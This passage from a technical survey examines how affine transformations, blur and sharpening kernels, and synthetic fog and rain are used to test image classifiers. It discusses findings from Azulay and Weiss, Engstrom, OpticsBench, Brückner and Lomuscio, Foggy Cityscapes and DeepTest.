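Changing the camera's position has a different effect, because nearby objects move farther in the picture than distant ones. In a simple camera model, an object X metres to the side and Z metres away appears FX/Z pixels from the centre, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, moving the camera half a metre sideways shifts an object 5 metres away by 100 pixels and an object 50 metres away by 10. Moving it one metre forward enlarges the near object by 25% and the far one by 2%. Reproducing these changes requires the distance to each object, which an ordinary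 photograph doesn't record.

A shear can imitate a camera's sideways movement over a flat road. The road is closer to the camera lower in the picture, so each row shifts in proportion to how far it lies below the horizon. But the same shear slants every tree and pedestrian, which a real camera would still show upright.

An affine transformation also cannot reveal anything that the seed doesn't show, or hide one part of an object behind another. When a real camera moves, a child behind a parked car may come into view, and when a mug turns, its handle may disappear behind it. An affine transformation cannot even reproduce a side view of a flat road sign, in which the near edge looks longer than the far edge, because it keeps the top and bottom of the sign parallel.

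Living things also change shape. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) show a series of pictures in which an otter moves very slightly and a network's score for the correct class suddenly drops. Affine tests would miss this failure because they move all parts of the otter together.

### Do convolutional networks ignore shifts?

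A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image also shifts the filters' responses. Many networks then average each response over the whole image, which discards the response's position. This suggests the network's answer should not depend on where the object is, a property called translation invariance. Yuan, Pang and Wang argue that this invariance may hinder tests based on affine transformations.

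Their own results only weakly support this. On one ImageNet network, DeepTest exposed 614 errors in six hours and DeepHunter, a fuzzing tool that also uses affine transformations, exposed 7,455. But both tools apply other changes too, and DeepTest stopped early because it ran out of seeds, so its low count doesn't show that shifts or rotations are ineffective.

Azulay and Weiss explain why convolutional networks are not fully invariant to shifts. Most of these networks save computation by keeping only some of the filter responses, for example every second one. Suppose a filter responds to an object with (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Keeping positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so the response to the object is lost. If the picture moves one pixel to the left, the response becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the same positions give (0, 1, 0, 0). InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested,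 keeps one position in 60 along each direction after all such steps, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

Blurring the responses before discarding any of them is only a partial solution. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and then keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) for one picture and (1, 6, 1, 0) for its shifted copy. Both add up to 8, so their averages are the same. But networks also apply nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero. If the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

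Azulay and Weiss gave 1,000 ImageNet photographs to six trained networks and counted how often a one-pixel change altered the predicted class. In one test they cut a square from a photograph, then cut another square one pixel further along the diagonal. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For the three networks from the PyTorch library, the prediction changed in 6% to 7% of cases with the cut-out squares and 18% to 20% with the black background. The highest rates for any network approached 30%. Some of these changes were from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by less.

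The ImageNet photographs used to train the networks usually show the object in the centre, filling much of the frame. The networks were much more stable on pictures like these, and the rate of changed predictions approached zero for photographs that closely resembled the training set. Azulay and Weiss concluded that the networks had learned to tolerate shifts only in typical photographs.

### Rotations and larger shifts

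Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's size, with black borders. They drew random values from these ranges and also searched a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each seed. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks as a percentage.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
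|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst shift on the grid | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst rotation on the grid | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst rotation and shift on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Random shifts lower accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, so a tester who tries one random shift per image will find few new errors. Trying all 25 shifts on the grid will reveal many more. Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do in every comparison, probably because rotating an image also rotates every edge, and a convolutional network has no built-in way to treat a tilted edge like an upright one.

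Gradient methods for finding harmful noise work poorly for rotations and shifts. On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, while choosing the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced it to 47.8%. The error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search gets stuck at a minor peak. For the same reason, a network can be right at 10 and 20 degrees but wrong at 15. Testing a grid of angles can therefore miss errors. Ruling them out over the whole range requires a proof, which is the subject of the work by Yuan, Wang and Su.

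Resistance to harmful pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a digit classifier trained for this resistance, and its worst-case accuracy on the grid was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary classifier.

All of these results depend on the permitted range, which testers often set by eye. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles*, describe sampling values from a wide range, inspecting the pictures and narrowing the range until the pictures kept their meaning. For their experiments, they then rotated pictures of clothing until the network misclassified them. This search keeps only misclassified pictures, so the number of errors is little evidence of the network's reliability. The angle at which each error first appears is more informative, provided the label is still correct at that angle.

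### Shift tests on newer networks

The networks in the table date from 2017. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how they relate to one another. Even a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, trained two sizes of the XCiT vision transformer on ImageNet and tested them with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. The larger network classified 82.0% of unaltered images correctly and kept its prediction after 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts. When they searched a grid of shifts for the worst one, the larger network's accuracy fell to 70.9%, and the smaller network's fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

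They then redesigned the networks to filter out fine detail before each step that discards positions. The larger redesigned network kept its prediction after 99.5% of shifts and had a worst-case accuracy of 81.3%. It lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures but needed more computation. Shift tests would find very few failures in this network. Another design, which chooses which positions to keep based on the picture, never changed its prediction after whole-pixel shifts, but its larger version did after 6% of half-pixel shifts. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts would miss these changes, although half-pixel shifts also involve interpolation.

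Training on very large image collections doesn't remove sensitivity to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tests two networks trained this way, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, with one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 was the most accurate model in the comparison, but its consistency on a nearest-neighbour test was below 85%, and its score under the most harmful shift was below 63%.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older design still in use whose final layers have separate weights for each position, on images shifted by up to 50 pixels. Averaging the responses over the image before the final classification reduced the average relative loss from 0.09 to 0.05. Some sensitivity to shifts remained and followed a regular pattern, because the network pools its responses in fixed blocks and a shift changes which responses fall into the same block.

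These newer results concern shifts. They don't show how much the large losses that Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations have shrunk since 2017.

### Training with the same transformations

Developers often use data augmentation, which alters training images in the same ways that testers alter seed images. A network may therefore pass an affine test because it was trained on similar images.

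Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to their networks' training, using the same range as in the test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on randomly altered pictures rose from 60.9% to 90.9%, slightly above the new network's 90.0% on unaltered ones. Random testing would reveal no weakness in this network, but its worst-case accuracy was still only 58.9%. On ImageNet, the extra training raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 32.9%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.0% to 66.0%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture worked better, giving 52.8% accuracy in the worst case and 76.1% on unaltered pictures.

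Ordinary training already includes some practice with shifts, because developers usually train on random crops of each photograph. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without random cropping, accuracy under the worst shift dropped from 60.4% to 45.2% on ImageNet and from 66.2% to 46.1% on CIFAR-10. Much of the networks' tolerance of shifts therefore came from training rather than from the convolutional design.

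Yuan, Pang and Wang note that networks in use may already have been trained on affine changes, so they consider errors found by other means more valuable. They were promoting such a method, but the CIFAR-10 results support their point for random tests. A tester who knows how the network was trained can still make affine tests harder by searching for the worst case, using a different border, or going beyond the trained range without changing the correct label. Azulay and Weiss found that augmentation on CIFAR-10 mainly helped with pictures made by the same procedure as in training. For example, a network trained on enlarged and cropped pictures gained little stability on small pictures placed on a black background.

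## Convolutional filters: blur and sharpening

A convolutional filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixel and its neighbours, using the same weights at every position. This changes the edges and textures of objects but not their positions. The interpolation used to rotate a picture also takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, which is why rotated pictures look softer.

### How a kernel works

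The weights form a small table called the kernel. For an image I and a kernel K, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, write the result as

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l]

where the sum covers every position (k, l) in the kernel and (0, 0) is its centre. Signal-processing textbooks flip the kernel first, which makes no difference if it looks the same after a half turn. In a colour picture, the software filters each colour separately.

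A 3 × 3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9. Suppose it is applied to a patch with a vertical edge, where every row is 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90. The 3 × 3 block centred on the third pixel of a row contains six 0s and three 90s, so that pixel's new value is 3 × 90/9 = 30. The fourth pixel becomes 60. Every row is now 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90, with three steps of 30 levels instead of a single jump of 90.

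Away from the borders, each pixel of the seed contributes to nine new pixels, once with each weight. If the weights sum to 1, these contributions add up to the pixel's value, so the picture's mean brightness stays the same. Weights that summed to 0.9 would darken the picture by 10%. At the borders, the kernel reaches beyond the picture. If the software treats the outside as black, a plain grey picture with the value 90 darkens to 60 along its sides and 40 in its corners. Extending the picture with its mirror image avoids this.

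### What blur removes

A symmetric kernel multiplies each wave in the picture by a factor that depends only on the wave's frequency. For three equal weights in a row, the factor at f cycles per pixel is

(1 + 2 cos 2πf)/3

At f = 0 the factor is 1, so the filter keeps the mean brightness. At f = 1/3 it is 0, so stripes that repeat every three pixels vanish. At f = 1/2 it is −1/3, so light and dark stripes swap places: a row alternating between 0 and 90 becomes one alternating between 60 and 30.

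A Gaussian blur causes no such reversals. Its weights are proportional to exp(−(k² + l²)/2s²), where s is the width of the blur in pixels, and its factor is very nearly

exp(−2π²s²f²)

With s = 2, the blur keeps 99% of a wave's amplitude at 0.01 cycles per pixel, 45% at 0.1 and 0.7% at 0.25. In a picture 224 pixels wide, these frequencies are about 2, 22 and 56 cycles across the image.

Blur removes fine detail from a picture, whereas noise only covers it with random values. Averaging several noisy copies can therefore recover the detail. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, a wave with an amplitude of 50 levels shrinks to 0.36 levels when blurred, and rounding to whole pixel values can then erase it. Blur and noise thus tend to expose different weaknesses. Yin and colleagues found that some networks could classify photographs from fine detail alone, and a network that depends heavily on such detail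 is likely to fail on blurred pictures.

Blur can also remove the evidence for the label. A 9 × 9 average turns a 3 × 3 object that is 90 levels darker than its background into a smudge only 10 levels darker, but it barely affects an object 100 pixels wide. Labels that depend on larger features therefore remain valid under more blur. For example, a bird may be recognisable as a bird after blur has removed the wing markings that identify its species.

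### Common kernels and what they imitate

| Kernel | Weights | Process it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Box | equal inside a square | a sensor with larger, coarser pixels |
| Gaussian | largest at the centre, falling smoothly | many small sources of blur acting together |
| Disk | equal inside a circle | a lens focused at the wrong distance |
| Line | equal along a line | a camera moving steadily during the exposure |
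| Sharpening | positive at the centre, negative around it | edge enhancement by the camera's software |

The disk has the shape of the lens opening because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a small image of that opening. The length of the line is the distance the picture moves while the shutter is open. If the picture moves at 600 pixels per second and the exposure lasts 1/60 of a second, the line is 10 pixels long.

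A hand-held camera rarely moves in a straight line. For experiments on removing blur, *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026) simulates camera shake by generating curved paths, measuring how much of each path falls in each cell of a 33 × 33 grid, and scaling these amounts to sum to 1.

The basic sharpening kernel that Brückner and Lomuscio use has a 2 at the centre and −1/4 at each of the four nearest neighbours, which also sums to 1. At a vertical edge between the values 50 and 140, it changes the pixels on either side to 27.5 and 162.5, so a dark line and a light line appear along the edge. It doubles the contrast of stripes one pixel wide. It also roughly doubles the standard deviation of independent noise, so a sharpened photograph can look grainy. Sharpening only amplifies detail that is still in the image, so it cannot restore detail that a blur has erased.

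### Median and bilateral filters are not convolutions

Tian and colleagues count median and bilateral filters among DeepTest's convolutional blurs, and *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) lists median, minimum and maximum filters as "convolution-based". These filters all compute a pixel's new value from its neighbourhood, but none uses the fixed weights of a convolution.

Convolving the sum of two images gives the same result as convolving each image and then adding the results. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lacks this property, so it is not a convolution. For example, (90, 0, 0) and (0, 90, 0) both have a median of 0, but the sum of the two triples, (90, 90, 0), has a median of 90. A 3 × 3 median filter also removes an isolated bright pixel but leaves the vertical edge in the earlier example unchanged.

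A bilateral filter computes new weights for every pixel. It gives less weight to neighbours that are far away, as a Gaussian blur does, and also to neighbours with very different values. DeepTest sets the parameter for value differences to 75, so in a greyscale picture a neighbour that differs by 10 levels keeps 99% of its distance-based weight, and one that differs by 200 levels keeps 3%. The filter therefore smooths the texture inside an object and leaves strong outlines sharp.

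Image software uses median and bilateral filters to reduce noise, so errors on images filtered this way are better evidence of how a network performs on denoised images than on images from a poor lens. These filters account for three of DeepTest's ten distinct blur settings, so a total for "blur" combines two different tests. The other two changes in DeepTest's convolutional group, fog and rain, each combine several Photoshop filters.

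### Where one kernel departs from optics

Defocus blur depends on an object's distance from the camera, but a single disk kernel blurs the whole image equally. For example, suppose a camera has a sensor 36 mm wide and a 50 mm lens with an opening 25 mm wide, focused at 2 metres. When its picture is shrunk to 224 pixels across, a face at 2 metres is sharp, a point of light at 4 metres becomes a disk 2 pixels wide, and a street lamp on the horizon becomes a disk 4 pixels wide.

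Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, note that beyond a certain distance, several metres for a car camera, blur changes negligibly with depth. Using a single kernel for the whole image is therefore more defensible for distant traffic than for objects on a table.

*RealVDeblur* (2026), a work on removing blur from video, uses a three-dimensional model of the scene to get the distances right. It renders the scene from 32 points across the lens opening, all aimed at the same focal point, and averages the amounts of light in the resulting images. A filter on an ordinary image file instead averages pixel values that the camera has already tone-adjusted. With the simple tone curve from the section on pixel-level changes, an equal mixture of black and white light should give a stored value of about 186, but averaging the stored values 0 and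 255 gives about 128. Filtering therefore makes blurred lamps and reflections too dim in test images.

In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, but a blur filter applied to a finished photograph blurs the noise too. A 3 × 3 average cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, so the filtered image can be blurry yet have unusually little noise.

Lens errors vary across the frame too. A point of light may appear as a round spot in the middle of the picture and a comet-shaped smear near a corner, and its shape can differ between red and blue. *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* simulates blur that varies across the frame by mixing 25 kernels in different proportions at each pixel.

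No single kernel can reproduce the blur of a moving object in a still scene, such as a streaked cyclist in front of sharp houses. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) points out that object motion and camera motion are independent, so the blur in real photographs is inconsistent from one area to another. Its rendering method works only for static scenes, so it pastes patches with real motion blur into the training pictures. In *BOCCHI*, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 633 real photographs with local motion blur, on which people marked the blurred areas pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues judged that a common type of synthetic blur data does not reflect the blur of real cameras.

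Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, used blur from object motion to attack networks because such blur is common in practice. Their method searches for natural-looking blur that causes errors.

### Testing with kernels from lens optics

Müller and colleagues built a benchmark, OpticsBench, to find out whether the shape of a blur matters to classifiers. An ideal lens makes the light from a point converge on a single spot, while a flawed lens advances or delays parts of the light wave. They describe this error, W, as a combination of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, and calculate the kernel with a Fourier transform:

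h = |F{C · exp(−2πiW/λ)}|²

Here C is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside, and λ is the wavelength of the light. They then scale h so that its weights sum to 1. The calculation gives a separate 25 × 25 pixel kernel for each colour.

The benchmark covers four kinds of lens error at five strengths: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and a combination of defocus and spherical aberration. To make the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues matched each kernel to a disk kernel of the same strength, using criteria that included how much contrast the two kernels keep at each frequency. They then blurred the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with each type of error at each strength, making a million test images, and ran 70 networks on them.

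Müller and colleagues compared the networks' ranking under each lens error with their ranking under disk blur, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau was 0.276, which means the two rankings had the same order for only about 64% of pairs on average. They concluded that disk blur is a weak substitute for real lens errors.

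The disagreement may mostly concern networks that perform about equally well. Vision transformers were always among the top five. Müller and colleagues also published full results for five ordinarily trained networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet. At the middle strength, each of the four lens errors changed the order of only one of the ten pairs of networks. A disk test can probably separate a strong network from a weak one, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar ones.

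It is also a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. At the highest strength, one of the five networks, ResNet101, classified 22% of pictures correctly under disk blur, 21% under astigmatism and 32% under coma. A real lens would not normally degrade a whole photograph this much, according to Müller and colleagues, though it may do so to small objects such as distant pedestrians.

Training on lens kernels helped least with disk blur, which was not part of the training. At the middle strength, it raised the accuracy of another network, DenseNet161, by 18 points on disk blur and by 28 to 30 points on the four lens errors, so some of what the network learned applied only to the kernel shapes it was trained on.

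OpticsBench keeps some of the simplifications it criticises. It applies one kernel to the whole image, assuming that each image is a small part of a larger frame, and it isolates optical errors that occur together in real lenses. The networks it tests date from 2023 or earlier, so its accuracy figures are out of date.

### Proving that a blur cannot change the answer

A tester who tries only a few blurs may miss one that causes an error, but if only the kernel size varies, it is feasible to try them all. A 224 × 224 image allows 223 square kernel sizes, from 2 × 2 to 224 × 224, and *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* checks every one. The method also works for median filters, since it only requires running the network on each filtered image.

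The strength of a blur can also vary continuously, in which case no finite list of kernels covers every possible blur. According to Yuan, Wang and Su, existing methods in 2023 could certify resistance to blur only with a certain probability. A 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed aimed to cover every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values in its neighbourhood, which admits many images that no kernel can produce. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran the method on their own test networks, it did not prove robustness in any case, even for 3 × 3 kernels.

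They chose a narrower set. If P is a blur kernel and x the seed, they consider all the images

(1 − z)x + z(x ∗ P)

with z between 0 and a chosen strength of at most 1. These images lie on a straight line from the seed to the fully blurred picture, and a single number describes each of them. Brückner and Lomuscio add this formula to the network as an extra first layer, so an existing verification program can handle the rest.

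They tested small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and ResNet18, a much larger CIFAR-10 network with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many cases they proved safe for every z from 0 to 1, out of 45 for the digits and 50 for ResNet18.

| Change | Digits, 3 × 3 | Digits, 9 × 9 | ResNet18, 3 × 3 | ResNet18, 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
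| Motion at 0° | 44 | 26 | 42 | 19 |
| Motion at 45° | 44 | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Motion at 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Motion at 135° | 42 | 13 | 35 | 21 |

In all the other cases in the table, the program found an altered image that the network misclassified. Each set of 50 ResNet18 cases took between one and about four hours. The pictures are only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so a 9 × 9 kernel spans nearly a third of their width, and some of the blurred pictures may no longer be readable.

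Diagonal motion blur did the most damage to the digits, perhaps partly because a diagonal streak in a 9 × 9 kernel is about 40% longer than a horizontal or vertical one, though that cannot explain the gap between 0° and 90°. The angle mattered less on ResNet18, where diagonal motion did somewhat more damage with 3 × 3 kernels but not consistently with 9 × 9 ones. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) found stable results across angles. It mainly shows how much a proof depends on the set of images it covers, since between 156 and 185 cases were safe under restricted blur perturbations but only 53 to 126 under a broader class.

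The straight line in Brückner and Lomuscio's method also leaves out some ordinary blurs. Its midpoint is an equal mixture of the sharp seed and the blurred copy, not a blur of half the width. With a 9 × 9 box blur, the edge between 0 and 90 still has a sudden jump of 50 levels in this mixture, surrounded by a faint, wide haze. A camera that moves half as far produces a shorter streak instead, and a guarantee for that streak needs a separate proof with a smaller kernel.

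## Why whole-image changes suit only particular domains

A rotation, a blur or a fog filter applies one rule to the whole image, whatever the image shows, so it can produce fair tests for one classifier and worthless tests for another. The change may alter the correct label, or it might never occur where the classifier is meant to be used. The effect may also depend on facts about the scene that a photograph doesn't record, or software may have to learn it from examples that the tester doesn't have.

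### Labels that depend on orientation or position

A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a classifier that answers "9" is right and the seed's label is wrong for the rotated image. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls large rotations usually unsafe, especially for images of text, but reports that training with rotations of 1 to 30 degrees can help in most image-classification tasks. Mirroring is safe for most photographs of objects but not for digits and letters.

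Rotation harms some digits more than others. A half turn leaves 0, 1 and 8 nearly unchanged, but it turns 3, 4 and 7 into shapes that are not digits. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), linear classifiers learned to tell rotated digits apart by their original labels. They could separate 1s from 9s, but they got 13% of the 6s and 9s wrong. If a handwritten 9 were exactly an upside-down 6, turning both through every angle would produce identical sets of images, and no classifier could achieve an error rate below 50%. The lower error suggests that handwriting contains other clues to a digit's original orientation, but a person shown an upside-down 6 would still call it a 9.

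Shifts can change labels too. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training classifiers, adapts a standard list of image changes to photographs of house numbers. It drops rotation because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and sideways shifts because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame can look like a 3. It keeps vertical shifts and shears. A tester therefore has to judge each affine transformation separately, and sometimes each direction.

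Road scenes have a natural upright orientation, with the sky at the top and the road at the bottom, and the camera is fixed to the car. Photographs taken straight down from an aircraft usually have no natural upright, because the direction of flight decides which side is on top. Microscope images of tissue have none either, because a technician can lay the slice on the glass either way round. Rotating either kind of image by any angle preserves its label, provided the lost corners contain nothing important. A rotated aerial image can still be slightly unnatural. If a European archive stores its images with north at the top, midday shadows always point towards the top edge, and a half turn makes them point towards the bottom.

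A tester who knows how the correct output changes can still use the altered image, for example by requiring the answer "9" for an upside-down 6. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues call an output invariant if it should stay the same and equivariant if it should change along with the image. If a program draws boxes around pedestrians and the image shifts, each box should move by the same amount but keep its size and its "pedestrian" label. Steering angles follow no such simple rule under rotation, so Tian and colleagues excluded large rotations from their error counts.

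### Weather on handwritten digits

Some whole-image changes preserve the label but would not occur naturally in the domain. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, applied snow, fog, rain and cloud filters to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but not to MNIST, because weather does not affect images of handwritten digits. They also did not apply style transfer to MNIST, because it mainly changes colours and MNIST images are black and white.

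*MNIST-C* (2019) applies 15 changes, including fog, to MNIST digits. They were chosen from 31 candidates on the criteria that the digit keeps its meaning and that a classifier could plausibly encounter the change in use. Light fog meets the first criterion because a person can still read the digit, so a classifier's error on it is a real error. It is less plausible in use, since MNIST digits come from scanned forms and scanning does not involve fog. The cloudy pattern might pass for a stain, but a tester interested in stains would do better to imitate one. The benchmark's dotted lines and spatter are more plausible on a form.

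*RECAP* (2026) still tests digit classifiers with snow, frost and fog. It adapts its 15 changes, each applied at five strengths, from a benchmark for photographs and calls the resulting images MNIST-C. The 2019 dataset of the same name also uses 15 changes, but it lacks *RECAP*'s Gaussian noise, snow and frost, so two scores "on MNIST-C" can refer to different images.

The benchmark for photographs is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It adds fog to ImageNet's validation photographs, including those of indoor subjects such as pizza. The stated aim is to measure general robustness, on the reasoning that a network that improves on many different corruptions has probably become more robust overall. Foggy pictures of pizza can serve that aim, but the error rate on them is a poor guide to how often a food classifier will fail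 in a kitchen.

Affine transformations can also lack a real-world cause. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *DeepRoad* that the cameras of self-driving cars rarely record scenes like DeepTest's affine-transformed images.

### Fog depends on distance

Fog does two things to the light from an object. It scatters some of that light away, and it adds scattered daylight of its own. The standard model for one pixel is

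I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−b · distance)

where J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and b is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which works out at 2.996/b. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 kilometre, so b is at least 0.003 per metre.

Suppose b is 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of about 100 metres, and the fog has a brightness of 200. The table shows how the fog affects a dark car with a value of 50 on a road with a value of 100.

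| Distance | Light that survives | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 m | 74% | 89 | 126 | 37 |
| 50 m | 22% | 167 | 178 | 11 |
| 100 m | 5% | 193 | 195 | 2 |

The model can also be written as A + t(J − A), which is the contrast formula with A as the reference value and t as the factor. If everything in a picture were equally far away, fog would be an ordinary contrast change. In a street, the factor may have to be 0.74 for a nearby car and 0.05 for a distant one. A uniform haze with a factor of 0.5 is right only for objects 23 metres away. It is too heavy for closer objects and too light for farther ones. A convolutional filter cannot reproduce this variation either, because it uses the same weights everywhere.

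ImageNet-C and MNIST-C draw fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture from random numbers by repeatedly filling in the points between existing ones. The algorithm uses no information about the scene, so a distant tower can come out clearer than the tree in front of it. Distance matters less in a close-up, but realistic fog hardly shows at such short range. Fog would have to cut visibility to 17 metres to remove half the light from a dog 4 metres away.

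In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used the distance-based model to create Foggy Cityscapes from clear-weather street photographs. They estimated distances from pairs of pictures taken by two cameras side by side, since a nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. These estimates had large holes and errors, so they divided each picture into about 2,000 small regions and fitted a flat surface to each region that had enough reliable distances. They gave each remaining region the surface of a nearby region of similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the values of t while preserving the edges visible in the photograph.

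Even with good distances, fog looked unrealistic when added to a sunlit street with sharp shadows, and most of the photographs showed clear skies. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which their method had taken the fog's brightness from a patch of sky. Of 3,475 finely labelled scenes, 550 (16%) qualified. They produced a version of each at five fog densities, with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50. They also added fog to 20,000 other photographs without this selection, accepting lower quality to get more images.

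The check against real fog used 101 photographs of foggy streets and a network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, was 34.9% on these photographs. Further training on 498 of the artificial foggy scenes raised it to 37.8%. Training on a cruder version of the fog, which filled each hole with the nearest known distance and skipped the smoothing, raised it to 36.2%. These results are about training, and they depended on the training schedule. With a constant learning rate, the same 498 scenes left the score at 34.4%. The results still suggest that fog based on accurate distances is closer to real fog.

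Measuring distances is still the weak point of artificial fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports that surface textures appeared in the fog of Foggy Cityscapes, and it reduces the problem by using hand-drawn object outlines. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses computer-generated streets, in which the distance of every pixel is exact. It reports that the fog looks far more realistic, a judgment made by eye, though the streets themselves are artificial. *SynFog* (2024) still attributes holes and breaks in artificial fog to the difficulty of measuring distances outdoors. The fog model also assumes even fog in daylight, so it leaves out drifting banks and the glow around headlamps at night.

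### Rain and fog in DeepTest

Tian and colleagues combined Photoshop filters to simulate rain and fog, but these filters do not adjust for distance from the camera. They also used seven simpler changes, including affine transformations with the ranges given earlier and rotations in ten steps of 3 degrees. For the others, they raised brightness by 10 to 100 levels, multiplied pixel values by 1.2 to 3.0 to adjust contrast, and blurred images with kernels up to 9 pixels across.

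They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The tolerance described earlier is λ times each network's mean squared error, so a less accurate network is allowed a larger deviation. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Taken at face value, the published errors imply that at λ = 5 Rambo could deviate by 12.5 degrees, Chauffeur by 13.7 and Epoch by 17.7.

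The table shows the errors at λ = 5. "Guided combinations" are images altered by several changes, which a search selected because they activated more neurons. The last column gives the false positives, where Tian and colleagues looked at the images and judged the steering safe.

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
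| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

The text of the DeepTest paper reports 4,448 errors for rain and 741 for fog, but the counts for the separate networks add up to 741 for rain and 4,448 for fog. One network, Rambo, produced 92% of the fog errors, and another, Chauffeur, produced 88% of the rain errors. For Chauffeur alone, rain caused three times as many errors as fog.

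The totals are also not comparable with the 330 errors for simple changes. Tian and colleagues filtered those by the change in mean error, with a limit of 0.03, but exempted rain and fog because weather doesn't alter where the road goes. That argument is sound for steering, and it depends on knowledge of the domain. Without the exemption, some of the fog results would have been excluded. In a separate experiment, Epoch's mean squared error rose from 0.10 on unaltered images to 0.13 in rain and 0.18 in fog, so fog would have exceeded the limit and rain would only just have met it.

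The 130 false positives make up 2% of the 6,339 reported errors, but the share varies from 8% for the simple changes to less than 1% for fog. One published false positive is a road scene shifted by 50 pixels in each direction. The difference makes sense because shifting the picture moves the road within it, while adding fog does not. Tian and colleagues call their check subjective and approximate. They checked only whether the steering was safe, not whether the fog looked realistic, and they acknowledge that real weather might not reproduce their images exactly.

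Zhang and colleagues say that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain like lines drawn over the scene, whereas real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. They argue that when few test images look authentic, a tester cannot tell whether an error comes from a flaw in the network or from the test itself.

### Learning snow from photographs of snow

Snow changes a road differently from the trees beside it, so a filter that treats all pixels alike cannot produce it. DeepRoad, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a learned method called UNIT. One network encodes sunny photographs as numbers that describe the scene, and another encodes snowy ones. Two more networks decode such numbers into a sunny or a snowy picture. To make a snowy test image, DeepRoad encodes a sunny photograph and decodes it as a snowy one.

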